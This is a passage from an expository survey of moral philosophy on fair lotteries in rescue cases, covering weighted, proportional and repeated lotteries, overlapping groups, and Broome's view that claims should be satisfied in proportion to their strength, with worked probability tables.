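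David could reply that he is the one who lives alone. Spiegel presses this point, arguing that although the owner adds nothing up, the way people happen to be grouped still decides who has good odds, and many of us think we should compensate people for such bad luck instead of passing it on to them. That fairly describes what happens to David. But compensating him fully would mean going back to the coin, and then C could again complain that the rescuer acts as if C were not there. Spiegel also thinks that the wheel becomes less plausible as the larger group grows, and that it already looks doubtful with a hundred people against one. This objection applies to any lottery that leaves the lone person a chance, and it is stronger against a coin.

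Groups of the same size raise a different doubt. With two people on each side, Timmermann's rescuer draws one of four names, although tossing a coin would also give everyone a one-in-two chance of rescue. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* reads him as valuing a separate, equal chance for each person, which would make tossing the coin in some sense wrong, and calls this overly formalistic. That criticism seems right, because if all four people are in plain view and their odds are the same either way, it is hard to see what any of them would lose from a coin toss.

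### Hirose's objections

Iwao Hirose attacked weighted lotteries in 2007. He objected that nobody had given a good reason for making the chances unequal in this particular way, and Saunders sets out his objections to answer them. According to a review of his later book *Moral Aggregation*, Hirose thinks the drug should go directly to the five, so he was not defending Taurek's coin.

He also doubted that we should distribute chances at all. Suppose there are two loaves of bread and two hungry people. If tossing a coin were enough to show equal concern, it would be fair to toss one coin for both loaves, yet it is plainly fairer to give each person a loaf. Saunders agrees about the loaves but thinks we can explain this without giving up on lotteries. Tossing one coin for both loaves treats the two people equally but is certain to leave one of them hungry. Tossing a separate coin for each loaf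 also treats them equally, and half the time they get one each. Drawing names from a hat without putting the first name back treats them equally too, and each person is sure to get a loaf. Among procedures that treat people as equals, we can choose the one with the best results. When the rescuer has time for only one trip, no procedure can give everyone a share of the good itself, and a chance of rescue is the next best thing to distribute.

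Hirose's main objections concern how to distribute those chances when the rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. If the three have equal claims, each should get a 1/3 chance. But if B and C pool their thirds, they each have a 2/3 chance of rescue while A still has 1/3, so Hirose concludes that they may not pool. The rescuer could then save exactly one of the three, or could let B and C share a single third, in which case A survives one time in three, B and C survive one time in three, and everybody dies the rest of the time. Both options are obviously wasteful. To avoid the waste and keep the chances equal, the rescuer has to give everyone the highest equal chance possible, 1/2, which is what Taurek's coin toss does.

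Timmermann can say that nobody in his lottery pools anything. Each person's chance of winning stays at 1/3, and C's extra chance of survival comes from the rescuer's duty to help C once B has won. Walden describes how Timmermann tried to keep these steps apart by having the rescuer set off for one person, find others on arrival, and only then acquire a duty to save them too. But in the cases philosophers argue about, the rescuer and A both know from the start that B and C are together. A wants to win only so that she can survive, so having an equal chance of winning will not comfort her much when she learns that C survives if either B or C wins.

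The other objection is that a rescuer who can't save everyone could just as well draw the name of someone *not* to save. Suppose the rescuer draws B's name. Going to B and C but saving only C would be monstrous, so the only way to respect the draw is to go to A. The same happens if the rescuer draws C's name. A therefore survives two times out of three, while B and C survive only if the rescuer draws A's name. Hirose calls this an inverse lottery. In Taurek's case, it would give David a 5/6 chance and each of the five a 1/6 chance.

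Walden raises the same objection directly against Timmermann, and thinks that every lottery can be reversed in this way. Nobody wants to use the inverse lottery, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The natural answer, that it tends to save fewer people, relies on the numbers, which Timmermann wanted to keep out.

### Saunders's draw of losers

Saunders points out that the inverse lottery depends on pooling. It counts B's bad luck as C's too, whereas Hirose's other objection was that people should not be allowed to combine their chances. Hirose's objections therefore pose a dilemma. If the rescuer allows pooling, there is no principled way to rule out the inverse lottery, and if not, the chances are equal again. Saunders's answer is to draw losers, as Hirose suggests, but not to pool them.

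Suppose again that B's name comes up first. B has lost, but A and C haven't. The rescuer can't save both of them, so there must be another draw between the two, and the rescuer saves the winner. If A's name had come up first, a second draw would have been pointless, because the rescuer can save B and C together. The draw therefore stops as soon as the rescuer can save everyone left in it.

| First loser | Second loser | Still in the draw | Probability |
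|---|---|---|---|
| A | No draw needed | B and C | 1/3 |
| B | A | C alone | 1/6 |
| B | C | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | B alone | 1/6 |
| C | B | A | 1/6 |

The rows add up to a 1/3 chance of survival for A. B and C survive together with probability 1/3, and each survives alone with probability 1/6, so each has a 1/2 chance overall. Saunders considers this perfectly fair even though the chances are unequal, because the rescuer treated all three names alike at every draw, and A was simply unlucky when her name came up.

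One time in three, though, the draw selects B or C alone, and the rescuer finds the other one there as well. Leaving that person behind would help nobody. Saunders thinks it would be "fetishistic" to do so merely because the person had lost a draw held to decide who would give way when the rescuer could not save everyone. If A somehow turned up beside B and C, the rescuer would take her aboard too, even though she had lost. So the rescuer saves B and C together even when the draw selects only one of them, which raises their chance of survival to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3 and leaves A's at 1/3.

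Saunders argues that this longer procedure, which is fair at each step, gives the same odds as the weighted lottery, so rescuers might as well hold the weighted lottery instead.

Timmermann worked through a case with three people and left open whether the odds are always proportional to group size. They are when the groups don't overlap. With *n* people in any number of separate groups, the rescuer draws losers until everyone still in the draw belongs to one group, then saves that whole group. If the drawing continued until only one name was left, the extra draws could remove only members of the winning group, so the last name would belong to that group. Every order of the names is equally likely, so each person has a 1/*n* chance of being last. A group of *k* people therefore wins with probability *k*/*n*.

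Walden notes that one good way to run a lottery is to draw every name and declare the last one the winner. Saunders's procedure works this way, so it is Timmermann's lottery run backwards and gives the same odds. Hirose's inverse lottery gives different odds because it stops after one loser and abandons her companions, whose names haven't been drawn. This is a good answer to the inverse lottery, and it doesn't rely on saving more people. When the rescuer draws B's name, B can no longer be the winner, but the lottery doesn't require her to die, so the rescuer has no need to avoid saving C just to make sure that B isn't saved too.

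The reply to the pooling objection is less complete. Comparing the procedures helps here. The average number of people each one saves is the sum of the three people's chances.

| Procedure | A's chance | Chance for B and for C | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save exactly one person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Inverse lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Draw of losers, spare person left behind | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
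| Draw of losers, spare person saved | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |

Until the rescuer saves the spare person, the draw of losers is worse than the coin for A and no better for B or C. The same is true in Taurek's case, which has six people. Each of the five stays in the draw if David's name comes up before hers, so each would have a 1/2 chance, the same as with the coin, while David's chance would fall from 1/2 to 1/6. Saunders thinks fairness calls for concern that is maximal as well as equal, so it is odd to call this stage perfectly fair when a coin would triple David's chance without lowering anyone else's.

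The lottery's advantages over the coin therefore all come from the last step. Saunders says this step may show a concern for better outcomes, or may follow from fairness itself if, as Brad Hooker suggests, fairness demands that we satisfy as many claims as we can once they no longer conflict. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* argues that both Timmermann's and Saunders's defences of the lottery become implausible if we consider only their non-consequentialist parts. That seems too harsh on the last step, because saving B along with C is better for B and worse for no one. Even Taurek could accept that as a reason without adding one person's loss to another's.

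But "worse for no one" depends on what we compare it with. Saunders says that reducing B's and C's chances would be levelling down, meaning that it would harm them without helping A. This is true once A has lost, but not before the first draw, when a rescuer could raise A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 by choosing the coin instead. Starting from equal thirds, the rescuer can stop wasting chances either by raising all three people to 1/2 or by leaving A at 1/3 and raising B and C to 2/3. A prefers the first option and B and C prefer the second, so we can't choose between them using the rule that we should help people when doing so harms nobody.

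Saunders has shown, contrary to Hirose, that a procedure that treats everyone alike can produce the proportional odds. But to persuade A that the rescuer should use that procedure instead of a coin toss, Saunders still needs C's complaint that a coin toss doesn't take C into account.

### When the rescuer discovers more people

The individualist lottery and the proportional lottery give the same odds when the rescuer knows who is in danger. Adams argues that they can require different things when the rescuer learns about some of the people only after the draw. Suppose someone sees two people on separate rocks, tosses a coin to decide whom to save, and then notices that each has a companion. The coin gave each pair a 1/2 chance, which is the right proportion for two against two, so the result can stand if only proportions matter. But a rescuer who follows Timmermann must draw again, because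 two of the four people were not included in the first draw.

John, the swimmer in Adams's longer case, is in a similar position. The first rock won his first draw at one against two, and the second rock won the next at one against three. But the final count is two against four, which gives the same odds as the first draw, so on Adams's reading the proportional lottery requires him to go back.

This violates what Adams calls the Anti-Transformation Requirement. Under this requirement, adding one newcomer to each side, with equal claims, cannot make John turn around without another draw. The requirement is weaker than the balancing argument Kamm and Scanlon use, on which the two newcomers would cancel out and John would have to stay on course.

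The individualist lottery satisfies this principle. Each time John discovers someone without a ticket, his earlier draw no longer counts and he has to hold another. He therefore never goes back to an old result just because the proportions in that draw turned out to be right.

It is less clear that the proportional lottery disrespects anyone when it sends John back. John turns around because he has learned that his first draw had the right odds and his second did not, which doesn't require the newcomer on the first rock to have a stronger claim. If a school wrongly threw out the result of an admissions ballot, held another, and then discovered its mistake, it might well reinstate the first result, and nobody would accuse it of valuing some children more than others. The trouble with this defence is that the school's first ballot included every child, while John's first draw left out half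 the people on the rocks.

So the defender of proportional chances should require a fresh draw. Kamm can easily accept this, since on her view groups get their chances only from their members. It would be a concession only for people who think a group's proportion of the total matters in itself, apart from its members, and it is hard to see why anyone would think that.

However, a fresh draw disadvantages whoever won the last one. The philosopher Gerard Vong raised the issue with a case in which two sailors, A and B, fall overboard and the ship has a single buoy. B wins a draw for it, but before anyone throws it, C and D fall in as well. On Broome's view, a fair chance at a good partly makes up for not getting it, so A has had his chance and the next draw is between B, C and D. Over both draws, A and B would each have had a 1/6 chance, and C and D 1/3 each. Vong objects that falling in late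 should not double anyone's chance. He would ignore the first result and hold a new draw among all four.

Broome pointed out that B could fairly be annoyed by this. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, takes B's side. If people kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Vong answered that B has a claim to rescue, not to the particular thing he won, and that B would have no complaint if the captain found a second, better buoy and threw him that one instead. Le Blevennec reverses the case, so that B wins the good buoy but the captain gives it to A and B has to struggle back with a defective one. B could reasonably ask why, even though both of them survived.

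Le Blevennec therefore adopts a compromise that Broome had suggested, in which the winner of each draw takes over the losers' chances in the next. In the second draw, B gets his own quarter and A's quarter, while C and D get a quarter each. Over both draws, everyone has had the same chance:

- A: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, since he stays in only if he wins the first draw
- B: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, by the same reasoning
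- C and D: 1/4 each

The same rule would work for John. Each of the first three people gets one ticket. When the lone person on the first rock wins, he takes the other two tickets and holds three, while the next person John notices gets one. In Adams's story the second rock wins that draw, so the newcomer on it now holds four tickets. The last two people, one on each rock, get one ticket each, and John draws again with a 5/6 chance for the second rock and 1/6 for the first. Over the whole series of draws, each of the six people has a 1/6 chance of being the final winner, so the first rock has a 1/3 chance and the second 2/3, just as if John had seen everyone at the start.

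The last person John notices on the first rock might still object. Her rock holds two of the six people, so a fresh draw would give it a 1/3 chance, but her companion has already lost his ticket, so she has only her own 1/6. John can reply that the odds were right for everyone before he drew any names. She may answer that he hadn't seen her then, and that he should give her rock the chance it would have if he started now.

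## When people belong to more than one group

In every rescue discussed so far, each person has belonged to exactly one group. Adams, for example, sets out the numbers problem only for groups that don't overlap. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, argued that this leaves out overlap cases, in which at least one person belongs to more than one of the groups a rescuer could save. He thought a lottery with equal chances is impossible in some of these cases and implausible in others.

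### Why equal and proportional chances both fail

Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, repeats one of Vong's examples. A rescuer can save one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A survives if the rescuer picks either of the first two couples, but B survives only if the rescuer picks the first. So A and B have the same chance only if the second couple has none. But then C has no chance, and giving everyone the same chance as C means everybody dies. Vong suggested giving each couple a 1/4 chance. A and D then have a 1/2 chance of survival and the other four have 1/4. No lottery can do better for the person with the lowest chance, because the chances of B, C, E and F always add up to 1.

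Overlapping groups are common outside philosophy. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can take either the twins and one other child, or the other three. Every child has a 60% chance if the school gives a 40% chance to the group of three and a 20% chance to each of the three groups that include the twins. But someone has to set up the draw this way. Two commercial programs that solve such problems always picked the other three children, for no clear reason, so the twins had no chance. Kidney exchanges, which match patients with one another's donors, face the same problem because there may be many ways to carry out the largest possible number of transplants. A draw for control of a shared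 AI would face it too if some people were loyal to more than one side.

Even when equal chances are possible, providing them may mean saving far too few people. Suppose that 1,000 people are in danger, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a rescuer can save numbers 1 to 500, numbers 501 to 1,000, or numbers 2 to 999. Person 1 belongs only to the first group, while person 2 belongs to the first and the third. Their chances are equal only if the third group has no chance of being chosen. To give everyone an equal chance, the rescuer would have to toss a coin between the two groups of 500, even though saving the third group would leave only two people behind.

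Kamm's proportional chances don't work either, because they add up to more than 1. Each of the four couples contains a third of the six people, so their chances total four thirds. Hausman considers scaling the chances down until they add up to 1. In the case of the 1,000 people, this gives each group of 500 about a 25% chance and the group of 998 about 50%. But person 2 counts towards two groups and person 1 towards only one, so the best defence of unequal chances, that everyone has the same influence on the draw, no longer applies.

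### Drawing people one at a time

In Timmermann's lottery, the rescuer draws one person and then saves everyone who can be saved with them. If the winner belongs to several groups, the rescuer still has to choose between those groups. The natural solution is to draw again from the people the rescuer could save along with the winner, and to continue until no choice remains. Tank and colleagues trace this suggestion to Vong and find earlier uses of repeated draws in work by Saunders and Kirsten Meyer.

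Vong tested the repeated lottery on a case in which the rescuer can save either half of 1,000 people (1 to 500, or 501 to 1,000) or any two of them. Suppose the first draw picks person 300. Since any pair can be saved, the other 999 people all stay in the second draw. If person 400 wins the second draw, the rescuer must save the whole first half, because the other 498 people in it can be saved too. If person 600 wins, the rescuer can save only those two. Of the 999 people in the second draw, 499 are in the first winner's half, so the chance of saving 500 people is 499/999, or 49.95%. The rescuer is therefore slightly more likely to save two people than 500, which Vong found "deeply implausible".

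Economists call the repeated lottery Random Priority. It puts everyone in a random order and gives each person in turn an outcome they like, unless this conflicts with what people earlier in the order have already secured. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study it as a way for people to choose between public projects. They show that taking part always improves a person's chance of a good outcome, unless it was already 100%. C could therefore not make the same complaint about this lottery as she made about the coin.

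But the repeated lottery can also make everybody worse off. Restated as a rescue, one of their cases involves six people. The rescuer can save either of two separate trios, or any of three separate pairs, each with one member from each trio. The person drawn first has two possible companions from their trio and one from their pair, so a pair wins a third of the time. Each person's chance of survival is 4/9. All six would prefer a coin toss between the two trios, which would give each of them a 1/2 chance.

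Vong's case of the 1,000 people has the same flaw. Each person has about a 25% chance of survival in the repeated lottery, but would have a 50% chance if a coin toss decided between the two halves. This seems a better objection than Vong's own. Even someone who refuses to compare 500 deaths with two can accept this objection, because the coin toss is better for every person.

### How Vong divides each person's share

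Vong's lottery starts like Kamm's, with an equal share of 1/*n* for each of the *n* people. People who belong to only one group put their whole share into it, while the others have to divide theirs between their groups. The simplest way is to divide it equally, but with the group of 998 this leaves a 50.1% chance that the rescuer saves one of the groups of 500 instead, which Vong called "an affront to absolute fairness".

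He therefore proposed an uneven split, in what he calls the exclusive composition-sensitive lottery. It depends on an idea for which Hausman uses the term "distributively relevant". One person is distributively relevant to another if the first belongs to at least one group that doesn't include the second. Bill, for example, is relevant to Ann if the rescuer could save Bill without her. Ann then has an interest in how Bill divides his share, since some of it may go to a group that would leave her behind. If every group with Bill in it also includes Ann, she benefits wherever his share goes, and he is not relevant to her. Each person divides their share between their groups in proportion to the number of members of each group to whom they are relevant. (Hausman's verbal summary counts in the other direction, but his calculations follow this rule.)

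Hausman works through an example with four people, Ann, Bill, Chuck and Diane, who each start with a share of 1/4. The possible groups are Ann and Bill; Ann, Bill and Chuck; Chuck and Diane; and Bill and Chuck.

- Ann belongs to the first two groups. Bill is in both of them, so she isn't relevant to him. She is relevant to Chuck, who is only in the trio, and so her whole share goes to the trio.
- Bill is relevant to Ann, because he could survive with Chuck alone, and to Chuck, because he could survive with Ann alone. He is therefore relevant to two people in the trio and to one in each of his two pairs. Half of his share goes to the trio and a quarter to each pair.
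- Chuck is relevant to all three of the others. Half of his share goes to the trio, a quarter to his pair with Bill and a quarter to his pair with Diane.
- Diane belongs to only one group, which gets her whole share.

| Group | From Ann | From Bill | From Chuck | From Diane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill | 0 | 1/16 | – | – | 1/16 |
| Ann, Bill and Chuck | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | – | 1/2 |
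| Chuck and Diane | – | – | 1/16 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Bill and Chuck | – | 1/16 | 1/16 | – | 1/8 |

If Ann and Bill win, the rescuer can save Chuck too, and it would be wasteful not to. So whenever the winning group is part of a larger one, Vong's rescuer draws again among the groups that contain it. Here the trio is the only such group, so it takes over the chances of both pairs inside it, which raises its total chance to 11/16. Ann and Bill each have an 11/16 chance of survival, and Diane has a 5/16 chance. Chuck is certain to survive because he belongs to both groups that can still win.

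The uneven split strongly favours the group of 998. Each of its members is relevant to 499 people in it but to only one person in their group of 500, so they put 499/500 of their share into the larger group. That group wins with a chance of 99.6%, and persons 1 and 1,000 have about 0.2% each. (Hausman gives 96% and 2%, which seems to be a slip.)

For the case with two halves and every possible pair, Tank and colleagues provide a general formula. Let *N* be the number of people in danger, and suppose they form separate large groups of *n* people each. The rescuer can save one of these large groups or any *k* people. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* people out of *a*, the chance that a large group wins Vong's lottery is

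P = [*n* − 1 + (*k* − 1) × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)] / [*n* − 1 + (*k* − 1) × C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1)]

With 1,000 people, halves of 500 and pairs, this comes to (499 + 499)/(499 + 999) = 998/1,498, or 66.6%, which Tank and colleagues give as about 66.7%. We can check the fraction by counting. Each person is relevant to 499 people in their half and to one person in each of 999 pairs, which makes 1,498. The half gets 499 of these directly and another 499 from the pairs inside it, since a rescuer who draws one of those pairs goes on to save the whole half.

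This is a clear improvement on 49.95%, but the chance of saving 500 people falls again when the case changes. If the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, the formula gives 249,001/997,501, or about 25%, so the rescuer is about three times as likely to save three people as 500. If we go back to pairs and add a third group of 500, Vong's lottery gives just under a 50% chance of saving 500. Tank and colleagues argue that if a chance below 50% was a reason to call Timmermann's lottery deeply implausible, Vong's is implausible too.

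### Groups that can never win

Hausman's main objection concerns the pairs inside larger groups. In his example, the rescuer never saves just Ann and Bill, or just Bill and Chuck, because the trio is always available. But these two pairs affect the chances of everyone except Chuck. If we remove them from the list, Ann and Bill each put their whole share into the trio. Chuck is relevant to two people in the trio and to one in his pair with Diane, so he puts two thirds of his share into the trio and the rest into the pair. Diane's chance rises from 5/16 to 1/3, although we removed only options that no sensible rescuer would take.

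The other ways of dividing the chances have the same problem, except for the repeated individualist lottery, which Hausman leaves aside. That lottery depends only on who can survive together, and the rescuer learns nothing new about that from the smaller pairs.

| Procedure | Diane's chance with all four groups | Diane's chance with only the two that can win |
|---|---|---|
| Vong's lottery | 5/16 (31%) | 1/3 (33%) |
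| Equal split of each share | 1/3 (33%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| Proportional chances, scaled down | 2/9 (22%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| Repeated individualist lottery | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |

Hausman thinks groups serve here only to show which outcomes are possible. Ann and Bill aren't bargaining with the others, so they shouldn't gain from being able to survive as a couple. He points out that deleting the smaller groups before calculating anything, though easy, wouldn't explain why the methods respond to them or show which method to use.

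In Hausman's example, Diane's chance changes by only about two percentage points. In the 1,000-person case, deleting these groups removes Vong's whole advantage. Without the pairs inside each half, each person is relevant to the 499 others in their half and to one person in each of 500 pairs that cross between the halves. The chance of saving 500 people falls from 66.6% to 499/999, the same as in the repeated individualist lottery.

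With triples the effect is far larger. Suppose that the rescuer can save either half, or any three people who don't all come from the same half. The chance of saving 500 people is less than 0.1% in Vong's lottery and about 25% in Timmermann's repeated individualist lottery. On average, Vong's lottery saves about three people and Timmermann's about 127. This seems to be a case in which the individualist lottery satisfies more claims than Vong's, though Tank and colleagues wrote that they could not construct one. It differs from their own case with triples only in leaving out groups that would never have been the final choice.

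### Whether larger groups must have better chances

Both lotteries sometimes make it likely that only a few people survive, and Tank and colleagues ask what standard of absolute fairness we can expect a weighted lottery to meet. Vong's complaint about the pairs suggests that the largest groups together should have a better chance than all the smaller groups together. But a lottery can fail this test even when nobody belongs to two groups. Suppose 1,000 people form 500 separate pairs, and another 500 people form one large group. If all 1,500 have an equal influence on the draw, one of the pairs must win two thirds of the time. Avoiding this requires giving some people less influence than others, which Tank and colleagues think would be comparatively unfair.

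A weaker standard says only that each larger group should have a better chance than each smaller one. This looks so modest that Saunders and Hirose used it to define weighted lotteries. Tank and colleagues show that it, too, conflicts with equal influence, using a case with six people:

| Group | Members | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/6 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 1/6 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 1/6 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 1/6 |
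| 5 | E, F | 1/3 |

E and F belong only to the last group, so both of their sixths go to it, giving it a 1/3 chance. The four trios share the remaining 2/3. Swapping the names of A, B, C and D in any way produces the same four trios, so a lottery that ignores names must give each trio 1/6. The pair is therefore twice as likely to win as any one trio. The proof uses only equal influence and the requirement that names make no difference, so it applies to every lottery that meets both conditions.

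This shows that the standard must be abandoned, but it is only a weak objection to the lotteries. The rescuer still saves three people two thirds of the time. A, B, C and D each belong to three of the trios and have a 1/2 chance of survival, compared with 1/3 for E and F. To give every trio a better chance than the pair, the rescuer would have to reduce E and F's chance to below 1/5, just because there are several ways to choose three people out of four. The standard compares groups, and the number of groups can grow without more people being in danger.

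Tank and colleagues propose measuring absolute fairness by degrees instead. They divide the average number of people a lottery saves by the largest number the rescuer could have saved. A lottery that always saves a largest group scores 1. With pairs, Vong's lottery saves 500 people about two thirds of the time and two people otherwise. It saves about 334 people on average, so it scores about 334/500, or 0.67.

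| Case with 1,000 people | Repeated individualist lottery | Vong's lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Either half, or any pair | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Either half, or any three people | 0.2538 | 0.2541 |

With triples, the two are almost equal. Tank and colleagues still think Vong's lottery does well on absolute fairness, but they find no support in these numbers for his harsh judgment of Timmermann's.

Both lotteries could score much higher, though. In either case, tossing a coin between the two halves scores 1 and gives all 1,000 people a 50% chance. It also fits with equal influence if each person puts their whole share into their own half. Aziz and colleagues study a general rule of this kind, which they call Conditional Utilitarian. Each person puts their whole 1/*n* into the largest group they belong to, or divides it equally if several are tied for largest. They prove that this rule never does worse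 on average than Random Priority, and that smaller groups inside larger ones don't affect it. The low scores therefore came from letting people put part of their share into groups that were worse for everyone, not from equal influence itself.

The Conditional Utilitarian rule has its own drawbacks. When the rescuer can save the group of 998, persons 1 and 1,000 have only a 0.1% chance each, half of what Vong gives them. The rule can also waste chances. Suppose the rescuer can save the trio P, Q and R, or one of the pairs S and T, S and P, or T and Q. S and T each split their 1/5 share equally between their two pairs, so S–P and T–Q each get a 1/10 chance. If the rescuer moved one of these chances to S–T and the other to the trio, S, T, P and Q would be as likely to be saved as before, and R would be more likely.

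### Keeping the two kinds of fairness apart

Hausman doubts that any formula can balance absolute and comparative fairness correctly in every case. In the case with the group of 998, the best distribution for absolute fairness is very far from the best one for comparative fairness, and he doesn't find a compromise plausible. If the good is a lifesaving medicine, the rescuer should give it to the 998 people, although this is comparatively unfair to the other two. If the good is seats at a presidential inauguration, treating everyone equally may matter more than filling 498 extra seats. He would work out which distribution is fairest in each sense, then decide between them based on the circumstances, including how much the good would improve people's well-being.

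This is sensible advice for the two examples, but each kind of fairness still needs a definition. Absolute fairness is simple in the case of Ann and the others, since choosing the trio satisfies three claims out of four. For comparative fairness, Hausman suggests either making the chances as equal as possible, by minimizing their variance, or making the lowest chance as high as possible. The first method gives Ann and Bill a 6/11 chance and Diane 5/11, while the second gives all three 1/2. Chuck is certain to survive under both methods.

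Computer scientists often use a stricter version of the second idea, called leximin. It raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Leximin works even when equal chances are impossible, and Demeulemeester and colleagues show that it always gives a single answer. If two different sets of chances were tied for best, their average would be better than both. But raising the lowest chances can leave others very high. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) compares ways of drawing citizens' assemblies, where each volunteer could serve on many possible panels. No method does better than leximin for the person with the lowest chance, but leximin tends to make some volunteers very likely to be picked.

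A more serious problem with using leximin as the measure of comparative fairness is that it gives the same answer as Taurek's coin when the choice is between David and the five. Aziz and colleagues show that adding someone who belongs to exactly the same groups as another person never changes the result. This raises C's complaint again, since she belongs to the same group as B. Tank and colleagues would say that the coin is comparatively unfair for this reason, while Hausman's definition makes it the fairest choice. Distinguishing the two kinds of fairness therefore doesn't settle the dispute between equal chances and equal influence.

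Hausman finds all the proposed chances for Ann, Bill, Chuck and Diane plausible in the abstract. But he sees no good argument for calling any one proposal the fairest overall without knowing what the good is and what kind of claims the four people have to it.

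## Chances in proportion to the strength of claims

Everyone in the rescues so far has had an equally strong claim, so only the size and make-up of the groups could change the odds. But in a hospital, one patient may need a kidney more urgently than another. Broome's theory of fairness covers such cases. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires us to choose between candidates by chance, and argued that utilitarianism could not give an adequate answer. He set out his own answer more fully in *Fairness* (1990).

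Broome uses "claim" to mean something owed to a particular person, and he thinks a claim can come from a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Not every need creates one. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that someone who needs an onion for dinner might have a claim on a neighbour he once helped, but on hardly anyone else.

A utilitarian would add up all the reasons on each side and act on the larger total. Broome thought that doing this with claims would fail to recognise that people are separate from one another. He argued that fairness instead requires us to satisfy claims "in proportion to their strength". He did not mean "proportion" too precisely, but he did mean that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more, and weaker claims still require some.

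This is easy when people can share the good. If two people have equal claims to some grain, each gets half, and if one claim is twice as strong, that person gets two thirds. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule as a formula. Let S(A) be the strength of A's claim, and suppose that A is one of *n* people who want the good. A's fair share is

S(A) / [S(A₁) + S(A₂) + … + S(Aₙ)]

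When people can't share the good, A's chance of winning it in a lottery is the same fraction. Broome says such a chance gives a claimant "surrogate satisfaction".

### Why giving the good to nobody counts as fair

Broome holds that we can't tell whether someone has been treated fairly without looking at how others with claims have fared. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. The hospital treats those claims unequally whichever patient it gives the kidney to. It would treat them equally if it threw the kidney away. Broome accepted this, and wrote that fairness is perfectly achieved when all the candidates get the same amount, even if that is nothing.

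Broome did not think the hospital should throw the kidney away. In his view, we should satisfy people's claims and we should satisfy them in proportion to their strength, but only the second requirement belongs to fairness. A doctor who let both patients die would therefore be perfectly fair but would be acting very badly. Wintein and Heilmann treat fairness as having both a comparative and an absolute dimension. On their view, wasting the kidney is perfectly fair in the comparative sense and as unfair as possible in the absolute sense. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "fairness", since both sides agree about what the doctor should do.

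Piller defends Broome's use of the word "fairness". Children who can't agree on a family outing would sometimes rather stay at home than see a brother or sister win the toss, and two rival firms might both prefer that a public resource go to neither of them. A harder case for Broome is a teacher who marks every essay by throwing dice. The students all get the same treatment, yet they surely have a complaint. Piller calls this injustice, not unfairness. He recalls that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat along with other protesters in 1968, supposedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, because everyone got beaten. A separate, comparative complaint would arise if the teacher properly read just one essay and gave it a bad mark. Its author could object that everyone else had got to try their luck with the dice.

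A lottery is therefore only second best. It gives the two patients equal chances but unequal outcomes, so it is less fair than wasting the kidney but fairer than giving it to one of them without a lottery. We should hold the lottery if the good it does outweighs the unfairness of the result, as saving a life plainly does. Other reasons can also outweigh the fairness of holding a lottery, which is why Broome would give Taurek's drug to the five without one. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome 1994) examines the same conflict in medical rationing, using Oregon's plan and its treatment of disabilities as the example.

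### One kidney and two unequal claims

In one of Sharadin's examples, Ann's claim to a donor organ is twice as strong as Bryant's. Broome's rule gives Ann a 2/3 chance of getting the organ and Bryant a 1/3 chance. The obvious alternative is to give it to Ann without a lottery.

Brad Hooker argued for the alternative with a more extreme case, which Piller quotes. One person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more, Broome's rule seems to give the finger about one chance in a thousand. Hooker asked how it could be right to take any risk of saving the finger instead of the life. Piller replies that the case mixes up fairness and benefit, since the medicine does far more good for one person than for the other. In a cleaner case, two workers finish a job early, so one of them can go home. If one did much more of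 the work, Piller too would be uneasy about a lottery that might send the other home. But if one did only slightly more, a lottery seems right. In a similar case of Broome's, two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of some food, and it is hard to believe that one of them should have no chance as soon as he is very slightly less hungry.

Piller thinks that Broome's theory can explain both reactions, because each procedure is unfair in a different way. Giving Ann the kidney outright denies Bryant a chance, while the lottery might satisfy the weaker claim, which is the less fair result. We can measure the unfairness of a result by the proportional share of the kidney that the loser misses out on. Ann's share is 2/3 and Bryant's is 1/3, so the unfairness is 1/3 if Ann wins and 2/3 if Bryant does.

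| Procedure | Ann's chance | Bryant's chance | Average unfairness of the result | Shortfall from a proportional chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | 100% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 (Bryant) |
| Weighted lottery | 67% | 33% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 (Ann) |

The lottery makes the result less fair by 1/9 on average, but it spares Bryant the loss of a 1/3 chance. So it is fairer overall if a given shortfall in someone's chance matters more than a third as much as the same shortfall in the result. More generally, if the stronger claimant's share is *s*, the lottery makes the result less fair by (1 − *s*)(2*s* − 1) on average and spares the weaker claimant the loss of a 1 − *s* chance. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the general threshold, 2*s* − 1, in place of a third. Piller discusses claims of 51% and 49%, where the threshold is 2%, and claims of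 90% and 10%, where it is 80%. He would hold a lottery in the first case and give the good to the stronger claimant in the second, which makes sense if a fair chance matters to some extent but less than a fair result.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, rejects this kind of weighing. He holds that fairness in the result always takes priority over fair chances, which matter only when the possible results are equally fair. Ann would then get the kidney even if her claim were only slightly stronger than Bryant's, and the hospital would draw lots only if their claims were equal.

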